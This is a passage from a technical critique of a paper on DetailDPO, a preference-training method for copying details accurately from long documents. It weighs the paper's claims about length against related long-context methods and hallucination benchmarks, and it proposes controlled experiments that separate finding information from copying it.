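The paper also concludes that DetailDPO's lead over generic preference optimisation widens with document length. The results by length can't support this because they compare DetailDPO only with the untrained model. Over the whole test set, generic DPO made 36% more errors than DetailDPO (0.15 against 0.11). If that ratio held at every length, DetailDPO's lead would grow with length from about three points to about five, even without any special advantage in long documents.

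### Did training improve the search?

The results suggest that DetailDPO taught the model more than careful copying. Suppose the model gets a detail right only if it finds the passage and then copies the detail correctly, and suppose length affects only the finding. If training improved only the copying, it would multiply the share of correct details by the same factor at every length. On the shortest inputs, this share rose from 78% to 92%, a factor of 1.18. The same factor would raise the share on the longest inputs from 64% to about 75%, but it actually rose to 85%. Either training also improved the finding, or length makes copying harder too.

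Training has plausibly made the model better at searching the documents. They are in the prompt during training, so the model can learn to favour 70.0 over a corrupted value by attending more to the passage that states the limit. DetailDPO's extra training on quotations also encourages this. On the longest inputs, the F1 score for citations rose from 0.31 to 0.65.

Another baseline confirms that search matters. Liu and colleagues used keyword search to pick five passages for the untrained model, which reduced its overall error rate from 0.28 to 0.23. They don't break this result down by length, which would be the most informative way to report it.

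Some of the length is also padding. In the paper's worked example, three regulations make up about 2,000 of the input's roughly 25,000 tokens. Ignoring padding is probably easier than choosing between similar limits in fifteen real regulations, so the error rates could be higher on a real collection of that length.

### Past the model's window

Liu and colleagues ran inputs of up to 64K tokens, but they list a context window of 32K tokens for the 7B model and a maximum training length of 32,768. They don't explain how they handled the longer inputs. They could have cut the inputs short, used a technique that extends the window, or run the model past its limit.

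The inputs are unlikely to have been cut heavily. If their lengths were spread evenly between 32K and 64K, and the details were spread evenly through each input, cutting at 32K would have removed about 31% of the details, but the trained model got only 15% wrong. The inputs could still have been cut if most were close to 32K or if the relevant documents came first.

If they did run the inputs whole, the set-up could have affected the scores considerably. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives results for the same 7B model on RULER, a set of synthetic tests such as finding planted facts in long texts. The model's average score over six lengths from 4K to 128K was 85.4 with two techniques for extending the context window and 80.1 without them. The techniques change nothing up to 32K, so the whole difference comes from the two longest lengths, where the average must have been about 69 with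 them and 53 without. DetailDPO and the untrained model presumably ran in the same way, so the comparison between them should be fair, but part of the rise in errors beyond 32K may come from the set-up rather than the difficulty of the documents.

Whole inputs would also make the last row of the table a test of transfer, as no training example could have been that long.

### Training on short inputs for use on long ones

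Other researchers have studied this kind of transfer directly, using the fact that a model usually answers better from a relevant excerpt than from the whole document. In *LongPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write a question about an excerpt of up to 32K tokens, then answer it once from the excerpt and once from the whole document, which could have up to 128K tokens in the first round. They then trained the model with the whole document as the prompt, the excerpt-based answer as the chosen response and the other answer as the rejected one.

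With these pairs, ordinary DPO left Mistral-7B's RULER average almost unchanged (66.4 before, 65.6 after), while LongPO raised it to 86.1. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference model. In LongPO, the log-ratio compares the trained model reading the whole document with the original model reading only the excerpt:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{long}}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{short}})$$

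Training therefore doesn't keep the model close to its own poor predictions on long inputs. However, the method includes no check that the answer from the excerpt is correct or better.

*SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025) chose the preferred answers by comparing them with known correct ones. It applies the preference loss only to short inputs and adds a penalty proportional to the absolute difference between the preferred answer's log-probability with the short input and with the long input. The preference loss is meant to teach the model to use information, and the penalty to teach it to find the same information among irrelevant documents. The short inputs averaged 1,100 tokens and the long ones 7,500. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on RULER's questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, and on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test with some inputs of more than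 128K words.

| | RULER, 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 29.3 |
| DPO on short inputs | 70.9 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 25.5 |
| DPO on long inputs | 71.0 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 29.7 |
| SoLoPO | 66.4 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 35.2 |

Short training inputs helped on long tests, but less than on short ones. DPO on short inputs gained 17 points at 4K and 12 at 32K, and it lowered the LongBench v2 score to about the level of guessing. DPO on 7,500-token inputs gained about as much at 32K as at 4K, and SoLoPO gained most at the longer lengths. This suggests training examples need some irrelevant text but need not be as long as the documents the model will be used on. However, Sun and colleagues built their training inputs by RULER's own method, so the RULER test resembles their training data. *Chunks as Arms* (2025) also reports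 that preference training on 8K–16K tokens improved question answering on inputs of more than 100K.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *OPSDL*, turned the same comparison into credit for individual tokens. The model answers a question with the whole document in view, and each token of its answer gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{short}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{long}}, y_{<t})}$$

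Suppose the model writes 75.0 instead of 70.0, and the wrong digit has a probability of 0.5 given the whole document but only 0.1 given the excerpt. The digit's advantage is −1.6, while "MPa", which is equally likely in both cases, gets zero. The method needs no factual labels, but it can only correct errors that the excerpt makes less likely. If the model copies 75.0 from the question, as in DetailDPO's example, the wrong digit may be just as likely given the excerpt, in which case it gets no penalty.

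At 128K, OPSDL raised Qwen2.5-7B's RULER score from 25.1 to 73.8, compared with 61.3 for LongPO trained on the same documents. At 32K and below, it lowered the scores slightly. The starting score of 25.1 is less than half the 55.1 in Qwen's own report, which is another sign that the set-up strongly affects scores past 32K.

### What these tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues say that their method reduces hallucinations, but they report only task scores. The main results for LongPO and SoLoPO are also task scores. An earlier paper, *LongReward* (2024), measured factual errors after DPO for long inputs, using 260 questions and two models. GPT-4o-mini judged 92.9% of the facts in one model's answers and 93.6% in the other's to be supported, both higher than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The models' answers averaged about 33 and 28 facts respectively, so each answer still had about two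 unsupported facts on average. LongReward ranks whole responses, so this result doesn't show whether token-level credit helps.

Checking facts also becomes harder as documents grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a judge checks every claim against as many as 40 documents, and warns that such judges become less reliable with longer inputs. The model's developers therefore added tasks built from databases. A program computes the answer, identifies the facts behind it and writes them into documents among distracting material. DetailDPO's synthetic documents have the same advantage, because the correct value is known however long the input is.

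DetailDPO's error rate also doesn't count answers that the model invents when the documents contain none, an error that often becomes more common as documents get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in the supplied documents. With 32K tokens of documents, only 7 of 35 models invented answers less than 10% of the time, even at their best settings. At 200K no model did, although a few models improved between 32K and 128K. A model can read documents well and still invent answers. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 found and read the right document for 88.3% of questions at 128K but invented answers to 30.4% of the unanswerable ones. DetailDPO's chosen responses always state a detail, so training might encourage the model to supply a limit where the regulations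 set none.

### Separating finding from copying

Liu and colleagues could start with their existing outputs. DetailDPO's answers name the document and segment behind each requirement, so an error that cites the wrong segment suggests the model failed to find the right one, while a wrong value with the right segment suggests it copied incorrectly. This is only a rough guide, because a model can cite the right passage and still take the number from the question.

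A controlled test would change the input instead, as Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They lengthened multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant essays and asked Llama-3.1-8B to recite the original text. It did so exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they hid the filler from the model, so that only the distance between the text and the question had changed. Some larger commercial models lost much less; with blank filler, GPT-4o lost only one point on the same kind of question. So, at least in small models, a longer input can reduce accuracy even when the model can find the relevant text.

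For DetailDPO, the test would put the same questions, with the same required details, to each model in four forms:

| Input | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Relevant passages only | Errors in copying or interpreting |
| Relevant passages plus blank filler | The effect of length alone |
| All the documents | Search among competing details |
| All the documents, with the relevant passages repeated before the question | The same length and distractions, with little need to search |

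The difference between the last two rows would measure the errors caused by search. The required details stay the same, so the answers would be about the same length. A separate test could vary the number of details requested while keeping the documents fixed.

A similar comparison should be made for the training data. One model would train on minimal-edit pairs with only the relevant passages in the prompt, and another on the same pairs with all the documents. If both did equally well when the passages were repeated, but the second did better when they were not, the second model would have learned to search from its long training inputs. Training both versions again on pairs of full answers sampled from the model would show whether minimal edits have any advantage in long documents.
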